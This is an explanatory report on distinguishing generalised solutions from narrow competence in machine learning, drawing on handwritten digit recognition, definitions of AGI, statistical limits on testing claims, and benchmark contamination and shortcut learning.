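# Telling a generalised solution from narrow competence in machine learning systems

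## What general and narrow mean for a machine learning system

A machine learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such systems translate text, read handwriting, write software and drive cars. Many of them do very well on the cases their builders worked with but fail on the wider problem those cases were meant to represent. A *generalised solution* is a system that meets a stated standard across the whole range of cases a problem presents, including cases unlike those its builders used. *Narrow competence* is good performance that holds only on cases, conditions or tasks close to those used to build the system. Anyone who buys, licenses or relies on a machine learning system needs to tell the two apart.

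Machines that read handwritten postcodes make a convenient example. The task is easy to picture, and researchers have measured it since the 1980s.

### How a model learns, and what a test score supports

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, from around 1990, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues described a network that read digits from US ZIP codes on mail that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The network took each digit as a 16 by 16 grid of grey values. It was a long formula with 2,578 adjustable numbers and ten outputs, one for each digit, and the strongest output counted as the answer. During training, the computer fed in a digit that a person had already labelled, measured how far the outputs were from the correct ones, and changed the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the gap. It went through the 9,840 training digits 30 times.

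The trained network misread 1.1% of the digits in its training set. That figure is a poor measure of how well it would read new mail, because a program could reach zero error on the training digits by storing every image with its answer and still be unable to read new ones. Researchers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and test the model on those. The network misread 3.4% of 2,707 held-out digits.

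The *distribution* is the mix of cases, with their frequencies, from which examples are drawn. If the held-out digits are a fair sample from a distribution, the error rate on them estimates the error rate on further digits from it, and the only uncertainty comes from which digits happened to be sampled. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) gives the usual formula for that uncertainty: an error rate ν on n independent examples has a 95% margin of about ±2√(ν(1 − ν)/n). An error rate of 1% on 10,000 digits therefore has a margin of about 0.2 percentage points. The formula applies only to further cases from the same distribution.

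Even within one test set, the score depends on the mix of examples as well as on the model. The Buffalo test set contained 2,007 handwritten digits and 700 printed ones, and the network made all its mistakes on handwritten digits. Its error rate was 3.4% on the whole set but about 4.6% on the handwritten digits alone, so the same network would have had the higher rate in a town where nobody used printed labels.

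### When the cases change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is given later. In 1992 the US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a trial of character-reading systems from 26 organisations that led, almost by accident, to an early measurement of this shift. The training digits offered to participants came from Census field workers, while the test digits came from high-school students, and most participants remarked that the test digits looked different and harder. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) describes the follow-up study, in which NIST trained the same type of system on digits from one group or the other and tested each version on new writers from both.

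| Writers in training | Error on Census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A buyer who took the 1.7% as the reader's error rate on American handwriting would have been wrong by a factor of four on the students' digits. Even the version trained on students misread 3.8% of their digits, so roughly two points of the five-point rise reflect harder handwriting and three reflect training on different writers. Sevens with a crossbar, a European habit, were far more common among the students. Kodak entered two versions of its system that differed only in whether crossed sevens had been added to the training digits, and the addition cut the error rate from 4.7% to 4.1%. Wilkinson and colleagues also point to motivation (the students filled in their forms in class because they had to) and to the different software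 that cut the digits out of the two sets of forms.

*Robustness* is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change but the task stays the same. The version with student training was more robust, because its error rate hardly changed between the two groups. Accuracy has fallen further under other shifts. In *Kannada-MNIST*, Prabhu (2019) trained a network on digits in the Kannada script of southern India. It read 96.8% of the main test set correctly, but 76.1% of a second set that Prabhu had collected as an out-of-domain test. *Finetuning Vision-Language Models as OCR Systems for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that a specialised Manchu reader got 99.8% of words right on synthetic images and 72.5% on 218 samples of real handwriting.

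*Transfer* is the use of what a system learned on some tasks to do a different task. A digit reader that can read crossed sevens is robust. It also shows transfer if its training on digits helps it learn to read letters.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and the post office

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. MNIST, the best-known benchmark for handwriting, was built from the same NIST digits. Its makers put Census workers and students in equal parts into both the training set and the test set, which removed the shift that had caused problems in the 1992 trial. This was sensible for a benchmark that, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), was intended from the beginning for comparing methods. MNIST has held up well in that role. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 test digits that the makers had never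 distributed. One network's error rate rose from 0.82% on the public test digits to 1.08% on the reconstructed ones, but Yadav and Bottou found that the ranking of methods stayed broadly reliable.

MNIST is weaker evidence about reading postcodes. The best systems now get 99.87% of MNIST's test digits right. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, combined single digits by the same writer into 10,000 valid ZIP codes and tested several ordinary MNIST-trained models on them. The best of these models misread 0.83% of single digits and 2.99% of whole codes. The error rate is higher for whole codes mostly because all five digits must be right. If the single-digit error rate is e, the expected rate for whole codes is 1 − (1 − e)⁵, or about 4.1% here, which is higher than the measured rate. Wagstaff saw the same gap with another type of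 model and thinks the different mix of digits in ZIP codes probably contributes.

Two further findings would matter to a postal service but do not show up in the MNIST score. About half of the wrong readings were valid ZIP codes, so a check against the official list would not catch them. The error rate varied by place, from zero in one Vermont sector to 8% in one Los Angeles sector.

Wagstaff's test still begins with digits that are already separate. On a real envelope, a system must first find the code and split it into digits. Contractors' software did this for the Buffalo network, and Le Cun and colleagues traced about half of the network's mistakes to digits that had been split badly. They also added a rule that rejected doubtful digits, which reduced the error rate to 1% on the handwritten digits that remained after 9% were rejected. So the error rate that a user would care about depended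 heavily on parts of the system outside the network.

A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions during a test, and a score always depends on both the model and the harness. This makes AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks over many steps, harder to compare, because two laboratories may test the same model in different harnesses. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes one remedy, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents through a shared harness on nine benchmarks.

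American sorting machines could read fewer than half of addresses in the 1990s and about 99% by 2024, according to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). People also send far fewer handwritten letters now, so the improvement reflects both better machines and easier addresses. More than 730 employees in Salt Lake City still decipher about 2.3 million images of illegible addresses a day.

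### Three meanings of "general"

A company that says its system reads handwriting "in general" may mean that the system is a generalised solution, which covers every case of one problem. The system would then read handwriting from any writer, pen or region at a stated error rate. The company may instead mean that reading handwriting is one of many different things the system can do, along with translation, arithmetic and programming. Or it may mean that the system learns quickly, so that a customer with an unfamiliar script need only supply a few examples. Breadth and quick learning are easy to confuse because both count as *general capability*, the ability of one system to do many different kinds of task or to learn new ones.

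In machine learning theory, "generalization" usually means performance on new examples after training. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, distinguish this from "generality", by which they mean how broadly and reliably a model performs across tasks.

A system can cover one problem completely and do nothing else. A pocket calculator adds any two numbers that fit on its display, and its inability to translate French is not considered a flaw. Learned systems seldom cover a problem completely, but they can come close to the human level on a narrow task. In the 1992 trial, the best digit reader misread 1.56% of the students' digits, and a person who classified the first 10,000 of them misread 1.57%. The Buffalo network was narrow in a stricter sense, because it had only ten outputs and could never have produced the letters that some countries use in their postcodes.

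The reverse case, breadth without reliability, is common among models that take in both images and text. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition*, Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan (2026) tested several such models on 2,465 lines of handwritten Urdu without any extra training. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5, had character error rates of 17% and 27%. Both beat a specialised reader of printed Urdu, which had a rate of 31%. Yet the better of the two still had a word error rate of 38%, too high for a task such as sorting mail. The comparison also slightly favours the general models, because the specialist had trained on print and was itself working under distribution shift. Yaqoob and colleagues expect that a reader trained on Urdu handwriting would do better. One open model wrote fluent Urdu unrelated to the image and scored worse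 than if it had output no text.

An average over many tasks can conceal this sort of weakness. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can have the same mean score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They also answer the objection that a specialised system is enough if it works, arguing that narrow systems tend to be brittle and hard to maintain once tasks drift. The Manchu study offers some support, because a fine-tuned vision-language model handled real handwriting better than the specialist did, though on only 218 samples. The Postal Service's experience suggests that narrow systems can be enough. Its dedicated address readers handle an enormous job without needing to translate or program, and people deal with the remainder. Breadth seems most useful where inputs are likely to change in ways nobody can list beforehand.

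Quick learning is different again, because it concerns what a system could do after some instruction. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *ExpertHTR* that general vision-language models are unreliable on handwriting and become strong readers only after targeted training. They gave a small model that training and added a module for fine visual detail. It reached a character error rate of 6.8% over 1,327 pages in six languages, and on one standard English collection it beat the best published specialised system, with 3.0% against 4.2%. The original model's value lay largely in how well it took further training, which a test before that training would have missed. These results do not show how *quickly* it learned. To measure that, one has to take a task that is new to the system and plot error against the number of training examples, as Wagstaff did for a simple digit reader.

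Judging the company's announcement therefore requires knowing which of these claims the company is making and what evidence would show it to be true. If the company claims full coverage of handwritten addresses, the evidence has to come from the whole range of mail, with separate error rates for the writers and regions least like those in training. The system's other abilities are irrelevant to that claim. A claim of breadth requires separate results for each task, including the worst results. A claim of quick learning requires a test on a task new to the system, with a limit on how much instruction it receives and a record of how its performance changes as it receives more.

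## Stating what kind of generality is claimed, and to what standard

Researchers have proposed several definitions of general intelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with roughly the breadth of human abilities. The same systems can rank differently under different definitions, so a company can pick the definition that favours its own system. It can also use the word "general" without defining it. A buyer's best protection is a written claim that a test could disprove.

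### Performance over every possible task

Legg and Hutter gave the broadest definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe any task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and it wins the coins if it is right. An agent's universal intelligence is

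Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses each action from what it has seen so far.
- μ is one environment, such as the coin game or chess.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.
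- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, breadth counts far more than depth. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because chess carries little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter calculate that Deep Blue would rank below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards in the past.

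This approach is attractive because nobody has to choose which tasks are important, a choice that could favour human strengths. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score especially well. But no program can compute K in general, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

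Legg and Hutter answer the first objection by distinguishing a definition from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed set of checks, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the definition as theory, but it is less helpful to a postal service, because how often it receives each kind of letter is not determined by the length of the programs that would describe them.

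### Speed of learning

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a known task can be a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can achieve that skill with enough training data or hand-written knowledge. His main example is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

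Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. For a chosen set of tasks, his measure is the average over tasks of

ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD ÷ (priors + experience).

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and Pr(C) is the probability of that course, so a system that succeeds only some of the time scores lower. GD, the generalisation difficulty, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the simplest program that handles the training cases is far from a program that handles the test cases. Priors are the share of a solution that the system contains before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training.

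Suppose two readers both reach 90% accuracy on a script, one after 50 examples and the other after 50,000. If they began with similar knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure. If the first had already seen the script, the comparison is unfair. The main practical difficulty is that nobody can say exactly what a model already knows after training on a large share of the public internet. The formula also uses shortest-program lengths, so, like Legg and Hutter's, it cannot be computed exactly. Chollet offers it as a guide for designing tests, and the ARC-AGI puzzles apply it.

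Chollet also rejects an absolute scale. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest. In his view, generality is always relative to a stated scope of tasks, and human tasks are the only scope that researchers can currently measure properly.

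*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiency is one sign of it. A buyer could object more simply that a system that has already learned the job may be all they need, even if it learned slowly, while a fast learner may be useless when it first arrives. Chollet himself accepts that single-purpose performance is a valid goal when the measure captures exactly what one wants.

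### Comparison with people

Other definitions compare systems with human performance. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "levels of AGI", which rate a system on performance and breadth. According to the summary in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Breadth is either narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces some of the original examples, in which the Go program AlphaGo is a virtuoso narrow system and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is a superhuman narrow one.

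The scheme prevents the common confusion of great depth with breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates it highly for making breadth an explicit dimension, but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail and that there is no set procedure for changing the benchmarks or levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), DeepMind's follow-up, adds a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It acknowledges that existing efforts leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

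Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reply to Morris and colleagues that two values are too few, because generality comes in degrees. They propose five grades above zero:

| Grade | Range of tasks | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
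| G.4 | Most domains of human thought | none given |
| G.5 | All of them | none given |

These grades are useful for describing scope, but they indicate almost nothing about quality. ChatGPT-3.5 and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a grade. The step from G.3 to G.4 also depends on the number of domains of human thought, which nobody has agreed on.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from psychology and divides human cognition into ten components worth 10% each, from general knowledge and mathematics to memory and speed. In 2025 GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing long-term memories. The component scores are more informative than the total. As *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes,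 the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one component can make up for a gap in another. A system with full marks in nine components and no ability to store memories would score 90%, yet a person with that gap could hold few ordinary jobs.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This ties the term to results that customers pay for, although researchers dispute whether paid work is the right test. The definition is also imprecise, because "most" allows failure on nearly half of the work, "humans" could mean typical workers or the best ones, and the set of valuable jobs changes as machines make some of them cheap.

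### One set of scores, three winners

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A postal company tests three systems on four jobs and records the percentage of cases each handles correctly. It then measures each system's accuracy on a script new to all three, before and after providing 50 labelled examples.

| | Specialist | Broad system | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading addresses | 98 | 66 | 58 |
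| Reading customs forms | 96 | 64 | 55 |
| Reading parcel labels | 94 | 62 | 52 |
| Answering complaints | 12 | 60 | 35 |
| **Mean of the four jobs** | **75** | 63 | 50 |
| **Lowest of the four** | 12 | **60** | 35 |
| **New script, before and after** | 5 to 15 | 40 to 48 | **10 to 80** |

The specialist has the highest mean score, the broad system has the highest minimum score, and the fast learner improves the most from the examples. Each vendor could truthfully advertise its system as the most general in the trial, by a different measure.

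The specialist's lead on the mean depends on how the company divided up the work. If the company counts the three reading jobs as one job and complaints as another, the specialist's mean falls to 54 and the broad system leads with 62. Dhar and colleagues define generality as expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks. Under this definition, the mean over all four jobs is the right one if reading makes up three quarters of the company's real work. They also use a second measure, borrowed from Hernández-Orallo, of how success is spread across easy and hard tasks.

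The lowest score also has weaknesses, because one badly designed task can decide the result, and adding tasks can lower the score but never raise it. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a compromise that takes the worst result within each family of abilities and requires it to reach a threshold in every family. A threshold would also stop the company from buying the broad system just because it came first, since a system that gets 60% of complaints right and misreads a third of addresses is not fit for either job.

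### Writing a claim that a test can refute

All the definitions above leave choices to the person who applies them, so a buyer should ask for those choices in writing. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, treat a capability as a family of tasks together with a rule for combining the results. In practice the claim must also state what help the system receives. "Our system reads handwriting" meets none of these requirements, and no result could refute it. The company could instead write:

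*Version 3 of the reader, with the official list of ZIP codes and no human help, will misread fewer than 1% of handwritten five-digit codes on letters posted in each of the 50 states in the first half of 2027. A code that the reader declines to answer counts as misread. The company will not retrain the reader during that period.*

The claim covers handwritten codes on letters from 50 states over six months. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends stating such a range as a rule for deciding which cases belong, rather than as a list of examples. A tester can then use the rule to draw cases the company has never seen. A phrase such as "legal tasks" or "ordinary mail" is too vague for this, because two people could disagree about whether it covers a given case.

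The claim sets an error limit of 1% for each state, which is much stricter than 1% for the country. Wagstaff saw error rates vary widely from place to place, and a national average could hide one small state where the reader fails constantly. An average is enough if errors do little harm and are spread evenly. A limit for the worst group is better if some customers would otherwise bear most of the errors. If a single failure could kill someone, the standard has to cover even the rarest failures, which are by far the hardest to test for.

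The claim also needs a definition of failure. If rejected codes did not count as failures, the company could meet almost any error limit by answering only the easy cases.

A claim of generality should state what help the system is allowed, including tools, human supervision, local data and retraining. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have a very different profile once developers give it a browser or a memory. Supervision is the easiest kind of help to overlook. If a clerk checks every doubtful code that a system reads, the error rate measures the combined performance of the system and the clerk. Local data and retraining matter most when a company claims that its system learns quickly, and the claim must then state how much of each is allowed.

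Reynolds's checklist has five fields: the object under test, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The period is easy to forget. Version 3 of a product may pass in June, and an untested version 4 may replace it in July under the same name.

### What a run of clean trials supports

Suppose a tester draws 300 letters at random and the reader gets every code right. It does not follow that the reader never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the largest p that could still plausibly have produced a clean run, and by convention treats anything with a chance below 5% as implausible. So

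(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 clean trials the limit is 1%, because a system with a true failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. To support a claim of "under 0.1%", the tester needs 3,000 clean trials, and to support "under one in a million", three million.

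The rule can support the 1% claim but cannot refute it. A reader with a true failure rate of 0.5% satisfies the claim, yet has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. One failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the tester then needs about 475 trials in total to support the same claim. A sensible plan therefore allows for a few failures and states in advance what each result will mean.

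Reynolds works through such a plan with invented results for a legal research assistant whose memos lawyers review. The law firm will accept serious defects in fewer than 3% of reviewed memos. On one type of request, 1 of 200 memos has a serious defect, which puts the upper limit at 2.35% and supports the claim that the assistant meets this standard. When the test adds irrelevant cases to the search results, 2 of 200 have one, which raises the upper limit to 3.11% and leaves the claim unresolved. On another type of request, 18 of 200 have one, and the claim is false because the lower limit is 5.9%. A simple pass mark on the observed rate would have passed both of the first two results, since both rates are far below 3%. The firm also bans citations that don't lead to a source, and the first group of memos contains none. By the rule of three, finding none in 200 memos supports a rate under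 1.5% but can't establish that the rate is zero.

The trials must be independent. If three people wrote all 300 envelopes, the test gives little evidence of how well the system reads anyone else's handwriting. The trials must also come from the range of cases the claim covers. In NIST's study of Census workers' and students' handwriting, testing more of the workers' digits would never have revealed the higher error rate on the students' digits.

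Setting a separate limit for each of 50 states takes many more trials than setting one national limit. With 300 clean trials per state, the tester needs 15,000 letters. Each state's limit still has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so it would be unsurprising if a few of the 50 were wrong. To be 95% confident in all 50 at once, the tester can allow each state a 0.1% chance of error, which takes about 690 clean trials per state, or 34,500 in total. Wu and colleagues prove that when groups have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow at least in proportion to the number of groups. Fewer tests can be enough when the groups overlap. If the same styles of handwriting occur in every state in different proportions, the tester can use one shared sample for all the states and reweight the results to match each state's mix.

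Random trials can't justify a claim that a system never fails unless they cover every case. Wu and colleagues show how serious this problem is with a simple argument that can be applied to a program that adds two 20-bit numbers. There are about 1.1 trillion possible pairs. Suppose the program is either perfect or wrong only on one block of 1,001 pairs at an unknown location. A tester who tries 274 million pairs has at most about a 25% chance of hitting the block, and a tester who misses it can't tell whether the program is perfect. Passing every test would easily support a claim that errors are rarer than one in a million, but not a claim that there are none.

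Tests can establish more when we know something about how a program can fail. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a program is certain to compute some parity function, 20 random tests leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing to detect that it computes the wrong one. Large neural networks have no such guarantee, so a claim about their rarest failures needs more evidence than a test score.

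### From tested cases to untested ones

Random sampling justifies a conclusion about further cases from the same source, however the system works internally. Most claims of generality extend further, to new writers, new jobs or a later version of the product. Reynolds uses *projectibility*, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, for the question of whether evidence supports a particular extension of this kind. Goodman pointed out that the same observations always fit more than one general rule. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule "emeralds are green", but also the rule "emeralds are green if first examined before a certain future date, and otherwise blue". The two rules predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date, and past observations do not show which rule is right.

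Unlike Goodman's second rule, the rival descriptions of a test result are often plausible. A low error rate on Census workers' digits fits both "this system reads American handwriting" and "this system reads the handwriting of Census workers". Testing on more digits from Census workers would not distinguish the two. A useful test is one where the two descriptions imply different results, such as a test on the students' digits.

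Reynolds lists four kinds of evidence that can support the wider description. Testers can sample directly from the cases that the claim covers. They can vary a feature that might matter, such as the pen or the paper, and see whether the result holds. They can draw on background knowledge about which differences are likely to be harmless. And they can repeat the test in a new region or year, or with a new version of the system. Direct sampling is the strongest when possible, since it needs the fewest assumptions. The others matter most for cases that do not exist yet, such as next year's mail.

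Inferring an ability from a score also needs support. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every such inference depends on a theory of capability, whether or not the evaluator states one. An ordinary benchmark average treats each question as equally informative and each error as random noise. Item response theory, which is common in school testing, estimates ability using the difficulty of each question and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Two models with the same percentage of correct answers can receive different ability estimates if they missed different questions. A third approach breaks ability into separate skills, so a failure on 3 + 4 − 1 could come from weak addition or weak subtraction.

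Psychologists developed these theories for people, and all of them treat mistakes as more or less random once ability is known. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break this assumption, because their accuracy shifts systematically with the wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding text. Most benchmarks contain only one wording of each question, so a score supports a claim about the questions in general only if the effects of wording cancel out on average. Testers can check this by rewording a sample. Jo and Wilson do not think that any one theory is correct, but they advise testers to state which one they are using so that readers can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

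Companies often combine several studies into one argument, which can be unsound even when each study is sound. Reynolds imagines one study in which a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly from supplied texts, and another in which lawyers catch 99% of invented citations. Neither study measures how often memos omit the most important case. If the system omits it in a fifth of memos, both findings remain true, but a fifth of the finished memos are defective. Similarly, vendors advertised commercial legal tools as free of invented content because the tools searched trusted databases, but Magesh and colleagues tested two of the leading products and found invented content in responses to more than 17% of queries for each.

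The findings of different studies can't always be combined, even when the studies cover the same cases. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores make fewer errors, and another finds that reviewers catch 90% of errors overall. Together, these findings don't show that the best system produces the best work after review. If weak systems invent citations, which are easy to spot, and strong systems leave out cases, which is harder to spot, reviewers will catch far fewer than 90% of the strong systems' errors. Comparing the reviewed work requires the catch rate for each system, which can't be worked out from the overall average.

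Buyers can often test a system on their own data instead of arguing from its benchmark results. A postal service considering a handwriting reader can run it on a random sample of its own letters and count the mistakes, using the same clerks and software that it will use afterwards. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local test takes the place of the benchmark and does not confirm it. A good result would justify buying that version of the reader for that mail, but it would not help prove the company's claim that the reader can read handwriting in general.

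## Ruling out memorised answers and shortcuts

A system can score well on a test without having the ability that the test is meant to measure. One cause is *contamination*, which means that the training data contains test questions or their answers. Another is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but has no lasting connection with the task. A buyer has to rule out both before treating a benchmark score as evidence of generality.

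Contamination is usually accidental. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that developers copy from the public web, where people post benchmark questions with solutions and discussion. Information about a benchmark can also leak without copying, if a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score. A contaminated model tends to do worse on new questions of the same kind, and it can sometimes recite the benchmark questions.

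Shortcuts come from how the data was collected. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but failed when the shapes swapped corners, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Ordinary held-out pictures would never have revealed this, since they had the same arrangement as the training pictures.

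### A shortcut in chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem in medicine. The researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. The images also differed in ways unrelated to disease, such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of images.

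On such data, a rule that ignores the lungs can score well. One such rule rates every Mount Sinai X-ray as high risk and every NIH X-ray as low risk. The usual score for a detector is the chance that it rates a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and about 20% of those without. The rule therefore ranks 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of pairs correctly and ties on another 25%, for a score of about 86%. The real network scored 93% on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals and 82% on X-rays from a third hospital system.

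Zech and colleagues then changed only the share of pneumonia cases at each hospital. When the two shares were equal, the network did about as well at the third hospital system as at the first two. When one hospital had ten times the other's share, the network's score at the first two rose, but there was no matching gain at the third. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital as a clue.

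### Searching the training data and splitting by date

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers usually look for matching strings of text. For example, OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words when it built GPT-3. Such searches miss reworded questions.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how many duplicates of test questions standard detection methods miss. They searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for the texts closest in meaning to each test question. They counted a text as a duplicate if another model judged that learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest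 site CodeForces. No standard method caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

The same researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the other half of the puzzles as on the half used for training. Accuracy on a second set of detective puzzles stayed flat. By this report's definition, the training produced narrow competence, because the gain extended only to new questions from the same benchmark. However, Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the detective puzzles before and after training, which weakens the evidence for that limit. In another trial, training on reworded MBPP exercises also raised the score on a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%.

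Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers may now want to train on every common kind of task, and that the product can be useful even if it generalises poorly. The objection is fair if a buyer's work closely resembles the benchmark, but not if the buyer needs the system to handle unfamiliar cases.

A match in the training data also does not prove that the model's score depends on it. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, in the training data. Yet all the models tested scored slightly higher on reworked versions of the questions, according to *Section 6* of an online guide to the model's system card (Anthropic's report on its tests). Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can seldom search it. Finding a question online does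 not show that a particular model trained on it, as *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) points out.

Outsiders can instead compare a model's results on questions published before and after its training, but one year's questions may be harder than another's. To account for this, *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared how each model ranked against that year's human contestants on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 problems than their 2025 results would predict, and one scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are probably less common in training data.

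Even a new contest can contain old material. Balunovic and colleagues found that problems similar to 8 of the 30 in AIME 2025 were already online, though most of the 8 were easy. Comparing scores on older and newer tests can also show no gap. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) found that models did not do significantly worse on Vietnam's new 2026 school exams than on the 2025 exams, which had been public for over a year. The 2025 exams may still have been in the training data, but if so, they made little measurable difference.

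The best models now do very well on newly written mathematics problems. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* in March that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad. These problems require full proofs, so a model cannot get such a score by remembering last year's answers.

### Fresh questions written to the old recipe

If nobody has published suitable new questions, testers can create some by following the method used to build the original benchmark as closely as possible. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website under similar instructions and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same.

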